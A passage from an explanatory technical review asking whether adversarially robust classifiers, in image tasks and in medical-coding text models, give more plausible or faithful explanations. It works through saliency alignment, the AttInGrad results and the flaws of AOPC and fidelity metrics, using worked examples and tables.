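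The stability score could be worse even if the explanations moved no more than before, because a robust model's output changes less under the same noise, which makes the explanation's movement look larger by comparison. Bhusal and colleagues improved the score by smoothing the network's internal feature maps, while keeping most of the gain in sparsity.

Stability is also a separate goal in medical text. In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) used adversarial training to make explanations of biomedical text classifiers less brittle under small input changes. But explanations that always highlight the same ward name would also be perfectly stable.

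### What happens to explanations of images

The hope for better explanations goes back to the observation by Tsipras and colleagues that the gradients of robust networks follow edges and objects. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, turned this into a number. They define the alignment between an image x and the gradient g of the predicted class's score as

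α = |x·g| / ‖g‖₂

The alignment is large when the gradient has the same pattern as the image. For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, the alignment equals the Euclidean distance from x to the decision boundary. In the three-number example, both are 1.25 / 2.29 = 0.55. A more robust linear model therefore has better-aligned gradients.

To test this in deep networks, Etmann and colleagues trained models with different strengths of a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the nearest adversarial example. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off. These models were trained without PGD noise, which suggests that the visual effect comes from robustness more generally. Alignment is an imperfect measure of interpretability. For instance, black pixels have a value of zero, so the gradient at those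 pixels affects alignment only through the gradient's overall length.

Whether robust models have better explanations also depends on the explanation method. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) applied nine attribution methods to 12 image classifiers. They checked whether the highest-scoring pixel lay inside a human-drawn box around the object, and how well the highlighted region matched the box. Robust models did significantly better with gradient-based methods. There was no significant difference with methods that use the last layer's feature maps or mask parts of the image and observe the output.

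This pattern is consistent with the gradient penalty's direct effect on the local gradient. It is weaker evidence that robust models use different parts of the image. If they did, the other methods should also have shown a difference.

Nourelahi and colleagues also tested the explanations by removing the highest-scoring pixels (deletion) or adding them to a blank image (insertion). Robust models did better on deletion and ordinary models did better on insertion. Both measures use the area under the model's confidence curve, where smaller is better for deletion and larger is better for insertion. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for its robust counterpart. If confidence falls in a straight line to zero, the areas are 0.45 and 0.28, so the robust model scores better on deletion even if the explanations are equally good. Its lower confidence also reduces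 its insertion score.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, give a geometric explanation. A decision boundary in a typical network consists of many flat pieces, and the gradient at an input may be perpendicular to a piece other than the nearest one. Robust models have smoother boundaries, so their gradients should better describe the boundary nearby. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the nearest boundary point they found was 59.9 for an ordinary model and 1.23 for a robust one.

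Part of that fall may reflect smaller gradients. If both gradients shrink by a factor of ten, so does the distance between them, even if their directions don't change. A better explanation method can also produce sharper explanations without any change to the model. Wang and colleagues did this for ordinary models by using information from nearby boundaries.

### Why the gradients follow objects

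A penalty on the gradient treats an object and its background alike, so something else must make the gradient focus on the object. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) argue that the data do this. Real images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and they model this part as a smooth surface called a manifold. To classify correctly, a model must respond to some changes along this surface. It does not need to respond to changes that lead off the surface, so a robustness penalty can remove those responses with little loss of accuracy.

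Suppose an image consists of two numbers and real images vary only in the first. A gradient of (3, 4) then has 16/25, or 64%, of its squared length in the second, off-manifold direction. For very small random noise, Srinivas and colleagues prove that this share equals the share of the model's sensitivity that comes from off-manifold noise. If training makes the model insensitive to such noise, the gradient approaches (3, 0). In their experiments with robust image models, greater off-manifold robustness was associated with gradients that looked more like real image structure.

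On this account, robustness helps only up to a point. A model with too little robustness still has off-manifold noise in its gradient, but too much also stops the model from responding to differences between the classes, which reduces both accuracy and alignment.

They also distinguish the signal, which carries information about the label, from distractors, which are statistically independent of it. The gradient of the best possible classifier contains only the signal. But a ward name that agrees with the pneumonia code 95% of the time is not a distractor, because it is not independent of the label, so even that classifier's gradient might highlight it.

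Later studies support the link between robustness and visible structure but also show its limits. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that saliency maps correlated with image edges at about +0.56 for robust models and −0.45 for an ordinary one. Training gradients to follow edges also made a model more robust, so robustness and edge-aligned gradients seem to promote each other. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes similar gradients in 1-Lipschitz networks, whose design limits how fast the output can change.

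*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in the inputs that a network assigns to a class. The overlap was only slightly better than chance, even for the most robust models. This is a reason for caution, because a robust network's gradient can look sensible at a real photograph while the network still assigns to the class a vast range of inputs that look nothing like it.

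### What is lost in text

People can't interpret an embedding gradient by looking at it, so the explanation has to combine the hundreds of numbers for each token into a single score. A sparse gradient doesn't necessarily produce sparse token scores. For example, if training sets half the gradient entries of every token to zero, every token still has a positive score, and if the remaining entries are spread evenly, the ranking stays the same.

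Making a token's gradient sparser can even raise its score. The gradients (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0, 0, 0) have the same sum of absolute values, so the l-infinity penalty is the same for both. Their lengths are 0.2 and 0.4, so concentrating the gradient in one coordinate doubles the token's score without increasing the penalty.

The off-manifold account explains how the ranking could improve. Suppose two tokens have gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 0), and the plausible replacements for each token differ from it only in the first coordinate. The gradient lengths are 5 and 4, so the first token ranks higher. If training removes the model's response to the second coordinate, the lengths become 3 and 4, and the order reverses. The token whose plausible replacements affect the model's output more then ranks first.

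It is uncertain how often this happens, because real text inputs do not form a smooth surface in embedding space. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but each embedding has only 768 dimensions, so the differences between token embeddings may well point in every direction. Only context makes some of these directions implausible, and the noise bound in PGD does not depend on context.

Another difficulty is that the zero point of an embedding is arbitrary. Suppose two tokens have embeddings (0.30, −0.20) and (0.05, 0.10), with gradients (1, 1) and (2, 2). Scoring each token by the length of its input-times-gradient vector gives 0.36 and 0.22. Adding 0.30 to the first number of every token embedding and subtracting it from the first number of every position embedding leaves all predictions and gradients unchanged, because the model adds the two embeddings together. But the scores become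 0.63 and 0.73, so the second token now ranks first.

Nielsen and colleagues require that models computing the same function get the same explanations, and they list this as a basic requirement. Input-times-gradient scores on token embeddings fail it in the example. If training changes the embedding table, some of the change in the scores could come from a shifted zero point rather than from different evidence. The length of the gradient does not depend on the zero point. Integrated gradients don't either if the baseline is a token, such as the padding token, because the shift moves both embeddings equally. Comparing models before and after PGD training with one of these scores would show whether the ranking changed for a reason other than a shifted zero point.

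## Do robust text classifiers give better explanations?

In the medical-coding study, PGD training did not make explanations more plausible. On the main test set, the scores were slightly lower than with ordinary training, and on a larger one they were mixed. Input gradient regularisation and token masking did a little better. Other researchers have reported that robust text classifiers give more faithful explanations, but they compared models using scores that depend on the model as well as on the explanation.

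### Comparing explanations with marked evidence

To measure plausibility, researchers usually compare the tokens that an explanation highlights with the tokens that people marked as evidence. Suppose a coder marked *pneum* and *onia* in "Admitted with severe pneumonia.", and an explanation highlights *pneum*, *onia* and the full stop. Precision is the share of highlighted tokens that the coder marked, here 2/3. Recall is the share of marked tokens that the explanation highlights, here 1. The F1 score combines the two:

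F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 0.80

This is the same formula as for the predicted codes, but it counts tokens instead of codes.

Attribution methods give every token a score, so F1 depends on the cut-off for highlighting. If the scores were 0.40 for *pneum*, 0.30 for the full stop and 0.15 for *onia*, a cut-off of 0.2 would exclude *onia* and lower F1 to 0.50.

### Masking tokens to test faithfulness

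Faithfulness tests don't require human annotations. A researcher replaces tokens one after another with a mask token and records how much the model's output drops. If the explanation is faithful, masking the highest-scoring tokens should lower the output quickly, and masking the lowest-scoring ones should barely change it.

Suppose a model gives the pneumonia code a probability of 0.90, and an explanation ranks four tokens in the order *pneumonia*, ward name, *cough*, comma. The table gives invented probabilities after each masking step.

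| Tokens masked | Probability, highest scores first | Drop | Probability, lowest scores first | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Average | | 0.725 | | 0.275 |

The average drop is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It is called comprehensiveness when the highest-scoring tokens are removed first (higher is better) and sufficiency when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first (lower is better).

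Edin and colleagues divide each drop by the original output, which would turn the averages above into 0.81 and 0.31. They also use only 100 steps for each score, because most tokens in a long summary have no effect and would dominate the average. Their comprehensiveness score covers the first 100 tokens masked, and their sufficiency score covers the last 100 steps, when only the highest-scoring tokens are left.

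### The data and the training methods

The evidence marks come from MDACE, a set of 302 hospital cases from the MIMIC-III database in which coders marked the text that justifies each code. Edin and colleagues used the discharge summaries, 181 for training, 60 for validation and 61 for testing. The test summaries have about 14 codes each, which gives roughly 850 explanations to check per model.

The coders did not mark all the evidence. If a summary mentions hypertension three times, they may have marked only the first mention. An explanation that highlights all three has a precision of 1/3, and one that highlights only the third scores zero. A low F1 score can therefore understate how useful an explanation is to a coder. F1 can also fall if training makes the model rely on a different mention of the same diagnosis.

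The researchers compared five training methods, with ten random seeds each:

- Ordinary training.
- PGD training.
- Input gradient regularisation.
- Token masking. For each batch, a gradient search looks for a mask that hides as much of the input as possible while barely changing the predictions. It ends up hiding about 90% of the embedding numbers. The model then learns to give the same predictions with and without the mask, while staying close to a frozen copy of the ordinarily trained model.
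- Supervised training, a method from the creators of MDACE. It trains the decoder's attention weights to match the marked evidence, so it needs marks for the training texts.

They also introduced an explanation method, AttInGrad, after noticing that attention weights and input-times-gradient scores tend to make different mistakes. AttInGrad multiplies the two scores for each token n and code j:

aₙ = Aⱼₙ · ‖ Xₙ ⊙ ∂fⱼ/∂Xₙ ‖₂

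Here Aⱼₙ is the attention weight. Suppose a comma has an attention weight of 0.50 and an input-times-gradient score of 0.05, while *pneumonia* has a weight of 0.30 and a score of 0.40. Attention alone ranks the comma first, but AttInGrad multiplies the two values, which gives 0.025 for the comma and 0.12 for *pneumonia*, and so reverses the order.

### Plausibility after PGD training

The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, on the 61 test summaries, with standard deviations over the ten seeds. DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input.

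| Explanation method | Ordinary | PGD | Gradient regularisation | Token masking | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 35.4 ± 8.3 | 37.7 ± 5.9 | 37.0 ± 5.5 | 42.2 ± 3.7 |
| Input times gradient | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 31.4 ± 1.4 | 33.0 ± 0.7 | 33.1 ± 1.4 | 32.0 ± 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 31.4 ± 4.2 | 33.1 ± 1.3 | 33.4 ± 2.8 | 32.2 ± 1.7 |
| DeepLift | 31.2 ± 1.5 | 30.9 ± 1.5 | 32.2 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.4 | 31.3 ± 1.2 |
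| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 39.3 ± 7.1 | 41.2 ± 4.0 | 41.9 ± 3.4 | 43.0 ± 1.9 |

PGD scored lower than ordinary training with all five explanation methods, but none of the differences is larger than its standard error. The large standard deviations suggest that one or two runs may have gone badly. For example, nine runs at 38% and one at 12% would give the mean and standard deviation in the PGD attention cell. A single bad run could also account for PGD's whole deficit with AttInGrad.

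The researchers then retrained all the models except the supervised one and tested them on 242 summaries, the original 61 plus the 181 used to train the supervised model.

| Explanation method | Ordinary | PGD | Gradient regularisation | Token masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.4 ± 2.7 | 37.7 ± 1.1 | 38.5 ± 1.1 | 36.8 ± 3.0 |
| Input times gradient | 32.0 ± 0.8 | 31.3 ± 1.0 | 33.2 ± 0.7 | 33.1 ± 0.9 |
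| Integrated gradients | 32.9 ± 1.7 | 31.8 ± 2.0 | 33.8 ± 1.5 | 33.6 ± 1.7 |
| DeepLift | 31.5 ± 0.8 | 30.8 ± 0.9 | 32.7 ± 0.7 | 32.5 ± 0.9 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 1.6 | 41.7 ± 0.8 | 42.2 ± 0.5 | 42.2 ± 1.7 |

This time PGD was ahead on attention and tied on AttInGrad. The standard deviation for attention fell from 8.3 to 1.1, which is consistent with a bad run in the first experiment. Edin and colleagues similarly suggest that gradient regularisation had better attention scores on the larger set because none of its ten runs happened to be an outlier.

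The three gradient-based methods (input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift) give more consistent results. With all three, PGD scored below ordinary training on both test sets, while gradient regularisation and token masking scored above it. For input times gradient, the gain from gradient regularisation is more than three times its standard error on each set, so it is probably real for these documents, but it is only a little over one percentage point.

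The gain from token masking could also come from the extra fine-tuning. The models trained with masking started from ordinarily trained models and were fine-tuned for one more epoch at a lower learning rate. A fair control would fine-tune the ordinary models in the same way, but without the mask.

### The claim in the abstract

The study's PGD results do not support the abstract's claim that "adversarial robustness training improves explanation plausibility", even though the study counts PGD as one of its three adversarial robustness methods. The paper's conclusion more accurately limits the improvement to gradient regularisation and token masking, and only for gradient-based explanations.

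Edin and colleagues also say they cannot tell why the other two methods helped. They speculate that techniques from image classification work less well on text. Another possible explanation for the PGD result is that the noise was too weak to change the model much. Nobody has tested whether these models are robust.

### Changing the explanation method helped more

Switching from attention to AttInGrad raised the ordinary model's F1 score from 36.6% to 41.5%, without any change to the model. The best of the three robust training methods added only 0.4 points to that. The result is close to the previous state of the art, the 42.2% reached using attention with a supervised model that needs costly evidence marks. AttInGrad also reduced the share of empty explanations from 21.1% to 3.0%.

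Much of AttInGrad's improvement over attention came from how it handles punctuation. Attention often gave high scores to tokens without letters or digits, and how often varied between training runs. Across the ten ordinary models, the share of these tokens among the top five correlated at −0.89 with the F1 score of the attention explanations. Setting their scores to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5% to 40.2%, about three quarters of the way to AttInGrad's 41.5%. The same change raised AttInGrad only to 42.4%.

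The supervised results help distinguish a better explanation from a better model. Supervised training raised the F1 score of attention by 5.6 points but raised that of input times gradient by only 0.4. If the model had learned to use better evidence, other explanation methods should have improved too. Edin and colleagues therefore suspect that supervision mainly improves the attention weights. By the same reasoning, the small but broad gains from gradient regularisation are a more promising sign that the model itself changed, and there is no such sign for PGD.

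Plausibility also depends on whether the model predicts the code. With AttInGrad, the ordinary model's explanations had an F1 score of 43.9% for codes it predicted correctly and 35.7% for codes it missed. A training method could therefore raise average plausibility just by improving predictions. This probably matters little in this study because all five methods predicted the codes about equally well.

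### Faithfulness and the number of tokens used

The faithfulness scores on the 61 summaries changed little with PGD. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

| Training | Attention | Input times gradient | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.82 / 0.29 | 0.75 / 0.17 | 0.86 / 0.22 |
| PGD | 0.84 / 0.28 | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.86 / 0.21 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.85 / 0.23 | 0.77 / 0.14 | 0.87 / 0.17 |
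| Token masking | 0.82 / 0.24 | 0.76 / 0.15 | 0.86 / 0.18 |
| Supervised | 0.84 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.26 | 0.86 / 0.34 |

Comparisons within a row are fairly reliable because the methods explain the same models. In every row, AttInGrad has the best comprehensiveness, and input times gradient has the best sufficiency.

Comparisons between rows are much less reliable. Models trained with gradient regularisation or token masking have better sufficiency scores than those trained ordinarily, but this could be because they respond differently to masked text rather than because their explanations are more accurate. Edin and colleagues raise this objection to earlier studies of robust text classifiers, and it also applies to their own table.

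They also hoped that robust models would rely on fewer tokens, and tried to test this using entropy, which is higher when the total attribution score is spread over more tokens. With input times gradient, the average entropy was 0.74 for ordinary training, 0.74 for gradient regularisation and 0.73 for token masking. The results for attention and AttInGrad varied just as little. The results table leaves out PGD, although its l-infinity bound on the noise gives the clearest theoretical reason to expect sparser gradients.

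The researchers call the test inconclusive because other changes in the scores could have hidden a drop in entropy. They also acknowledge a circularity. Knowing which tokens a model uses would require a perfect attribution method, and the study's purpose was to find a better attribution method.

All these results come from one hospital's records and one model architecture. The researchers also warn that many of their comparisons have low statistical power.

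### Earlier reports of more faithful explanations

Two earlier studies are the main evidence that robust training improves explanations of text classifiers. Neither tested embedding noise on its own.

In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) trained BERT and RoBERTa on texts in which their A2T attack had replaced words with synonyms. They explained the predictions with LIME, which hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the output. They then deleted up to ten of the most important words from each of 1,000 test texts and calculated the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

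| Model | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 |
| BERT, A2T training | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 |
| BERT, back-translation | 6.02 | 0.39 | 11.10 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| RoBERTa, A2T training | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |

A2T training raised the score in all six comparisons, though most of the gains were small. Yoo and Qi concluded that the training makes models more interpretable and suggested that RoBERTa may be less interpretable than BERT.

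Other numbers in the table cast doubt on the score itself. On Rotten Tomatoes, training BERT on back-translated texts cut the AOPC from 33.43 to 0.39, while accuracy barely changed (85.40% and 85.65%). RoBERTa's score there was 0.01. The dataset's snippets average about 20 words, so deleting the ten most important ones should leave little for an accurate classifier to go on. Either LIME ranked the words badly or the model's confidence stayed high on text that no longer supported it, and we can't tell which from the score.

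Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, introduced a training method called REGEX. It combines three things:

- Virtual adversarial training, the penalty on changed predictions that SMART also uses.
- Input gradient regularisation.
- Explanation-guided training. The method masks the tokens with the lowest integrated-gradients scores and trains the attention weights to match those scores, on both the full and the masked text.

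They compared REGEX with ordinary fine-tuning on six datasets. The table shows their results for SST, a set of film reviews. They reversed the sufficiency score, so higher is better in every column.

| Explanation method | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, REGEX | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, REGEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Attention | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
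| Input times gradient | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| DeepLift | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

These gains are much larger than those from A2T. The random scores serve as a control. They contain no information about the model, yet their sufficiency fell from 0.38 to 0.30, so the training must have changed how the model responds to masking. The real explanations still improved relative to the random ones. For integrated gradients, the lead in sufficiency over random scores grew from 0.03 to 0.19.

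However, the comparison does not show that robustness caused the improvement. Explanation-guided training masks low-scoring tokens, as the sufficiency test does, so REGEX models had already been trained on similar texts. The training also pushes attention towards integrated gradients, which directly changes one of the explanations under test.

### What masking does to different models

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Faithful to Whom?*, argue that masking tests are unsuitable for comparing text classifiers. They use a simpler score, fidelity, which is one minus the average share of tokens that must be masked before the predicted class changes. A text scores 0.7 if the prediction changes after three of its ten tokens are masked, and zero if the prediction never changes.

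In one of their examples, a classifier gave the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" a positive probability of 99.1%. Masking *beautiful*, *images* and *solemn* lowered this to 71.7%, but masking more words raised it to 94.8% when only *words* was left. The explanation had picked out sensible words, but its fidelity score was zero because the prediction stayed positive throughout.

How often the prediction stays the same when words are removed depends on the model. On a dataset for detecting toxic Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa had nearly the same F1 scores (0.903 and 0.907), but the prediction never changed for 9% of the texts with BERT and 86% with RoBERTa. Their fidelity scores were 0.304 and 0.118. About nine tenths of the comments are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so it is reasonable for the prediction to stay the same, even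 though this results in a low fidelity score.

Crothers and colleagues also found that masked texts have internal representations unlike those of ordinary texts. In short reviews, masking two important words was enough to move the representation far from those of the training data. The model's output on such texts is hard to predict, and two equally accurate models may respond quite differently.

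They then trained 32 models on adversarial texts, one for each combination of four datasets, two architectures and four word or character attacks. They concluded that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity. Their results on unaltered texts show a clearer pattern than this suggests:

| Datasets | Models with higher fidelity after training | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
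| Two sets of comments labelled for toxicity | 16 of 16 | 0.82 | – |
| Film reviews and climate tweets | 7 of 16 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

On the toxicity data, adversarial training raised fidelity every time, often by a lot. On the other two datasets, the changes were small, with some increases and some decreases. The large increases don't necessarily mean better explanations. Half of the training texts were adversarial, with misspelled or oddly chosen words. If the models learned to treat garbled text as a sign of toxicity, masking a few words in a harmless comment would change the prediction and raise fidelity. This is only a guess, but it can't be ruled out from the fidelity score.

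### How normalisation can reverse a ranking

Another difficulty is that the best and worst possible AOPC scores differ between models, even when the models' outputs on masked inputs are well defined, as *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows.

Their simplest example has two linear models with four inputs, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when masked:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

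f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1 when all inputs are present. The exact contribution of each input is its weight, so a perfect explanation exists for both models. Masking the inputs of f₁ from largest weight to smallest gives drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average to a comprehensiveness of 0.75. For f₂, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average to 0.90. The second score is higher only because f₂ depends mostly on one input.

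If adversarial training with PGD worked as hoped and made a classifier rely on fewer words, comprehensiveness would rise even if the explanations were no more accurate than before. Relying on fewer words may be a good thing, but it is a property of the model, not of the explanation, so it should not raise a faithfulness score.

The way a model combines its inputs can have an even larger effect. Suppose one classifier adds 0.7 to its output if either word of one pair is present, and 0.3 if either word of a second pair is present. Another classifier adds the same amounts only if both words of a pair are present. The first classifier resembles one reading a summary that mentions the diagnosis twice, where masking one mention doesn't change the output.

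| Masking order | Drops, either-word model | AOPC | Drops, both-words model | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 |
| Worst possible | 0, 0, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.325 | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.650 |

The worst explanation of the both-words model gets 0.650, which beats the best explanation of the either-word model at 0.600. To correct this, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues rescale each score between the model's own limits for that text:

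normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The best explanation of the either-word model then gets (0.600 − 0.325) / 0.275 = 1, and the worst explanation of the both-words model gets 0, so the ranking reverses. (One equation in the paper subtracts the highest possible score in the numerator. The algorithm subtracts the lowest, which is the version that gives values between 0 and 1.)

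Li and colleagues also call their scores normalised, but they divide by the drop in output when every token is masked. In this example, that drop is 1 for both models, so their normalisation would not change the misleading ranking.

Real classifiers show the same problem. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues compared rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. When models were ranked by comprehensiveness, the correlation ranged from 0.93 on IMDB down to 0.25 on AG News, where more than a third of model pairs swapped order. Rankings of explanation methods within one model were much more stable, with correlations of at least 0.81.

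They identified eleven studies at leading conferences that compare AOPC scores between models, including the one on REGEX. They did not repeat those studies with normalised scores, so the reported benefits of robust training may still be real. Normalisation also doesn't solve the problem that masked text is unlike ordinary text, because the limits it uses come from the model's outputs on masked text.

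### Normalised scores for medical coding

Normalising the faithfulness scores of the medical-coding models would be possible but would take a lot of computation. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of tokens, which is infeasible beyond about a dozen tokens. A beam search, which keeps only the most promising orders at each step, needs roughly B·N² passes through the model for a beam of size B and a text of N tokens. A beam of 5 was enough on most datasets, though AG News needed 1,000. With a beam of 5, a 512-token text takes about 1.3 million passes, or ten minutes on an A100 processor.

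A 3,000-token discharge summary would take 45 million passes for each code. But Edin and colleagues mask only 100 tokens when measuring comprehensiveness, so the search could also stop at 100 tokens, after about 1.5 million passes. Each pass would take longer than on a short text, so one code might need an hour or more. At that rate, fifty codes from each of the ten ordinary and ten PGD-trained models would take at least 1,000 GPU hours, nearly three times what it took to train the PGD models. The researcher could use a smaller beam to save time, provided that doubling its size doesn't change the limits.
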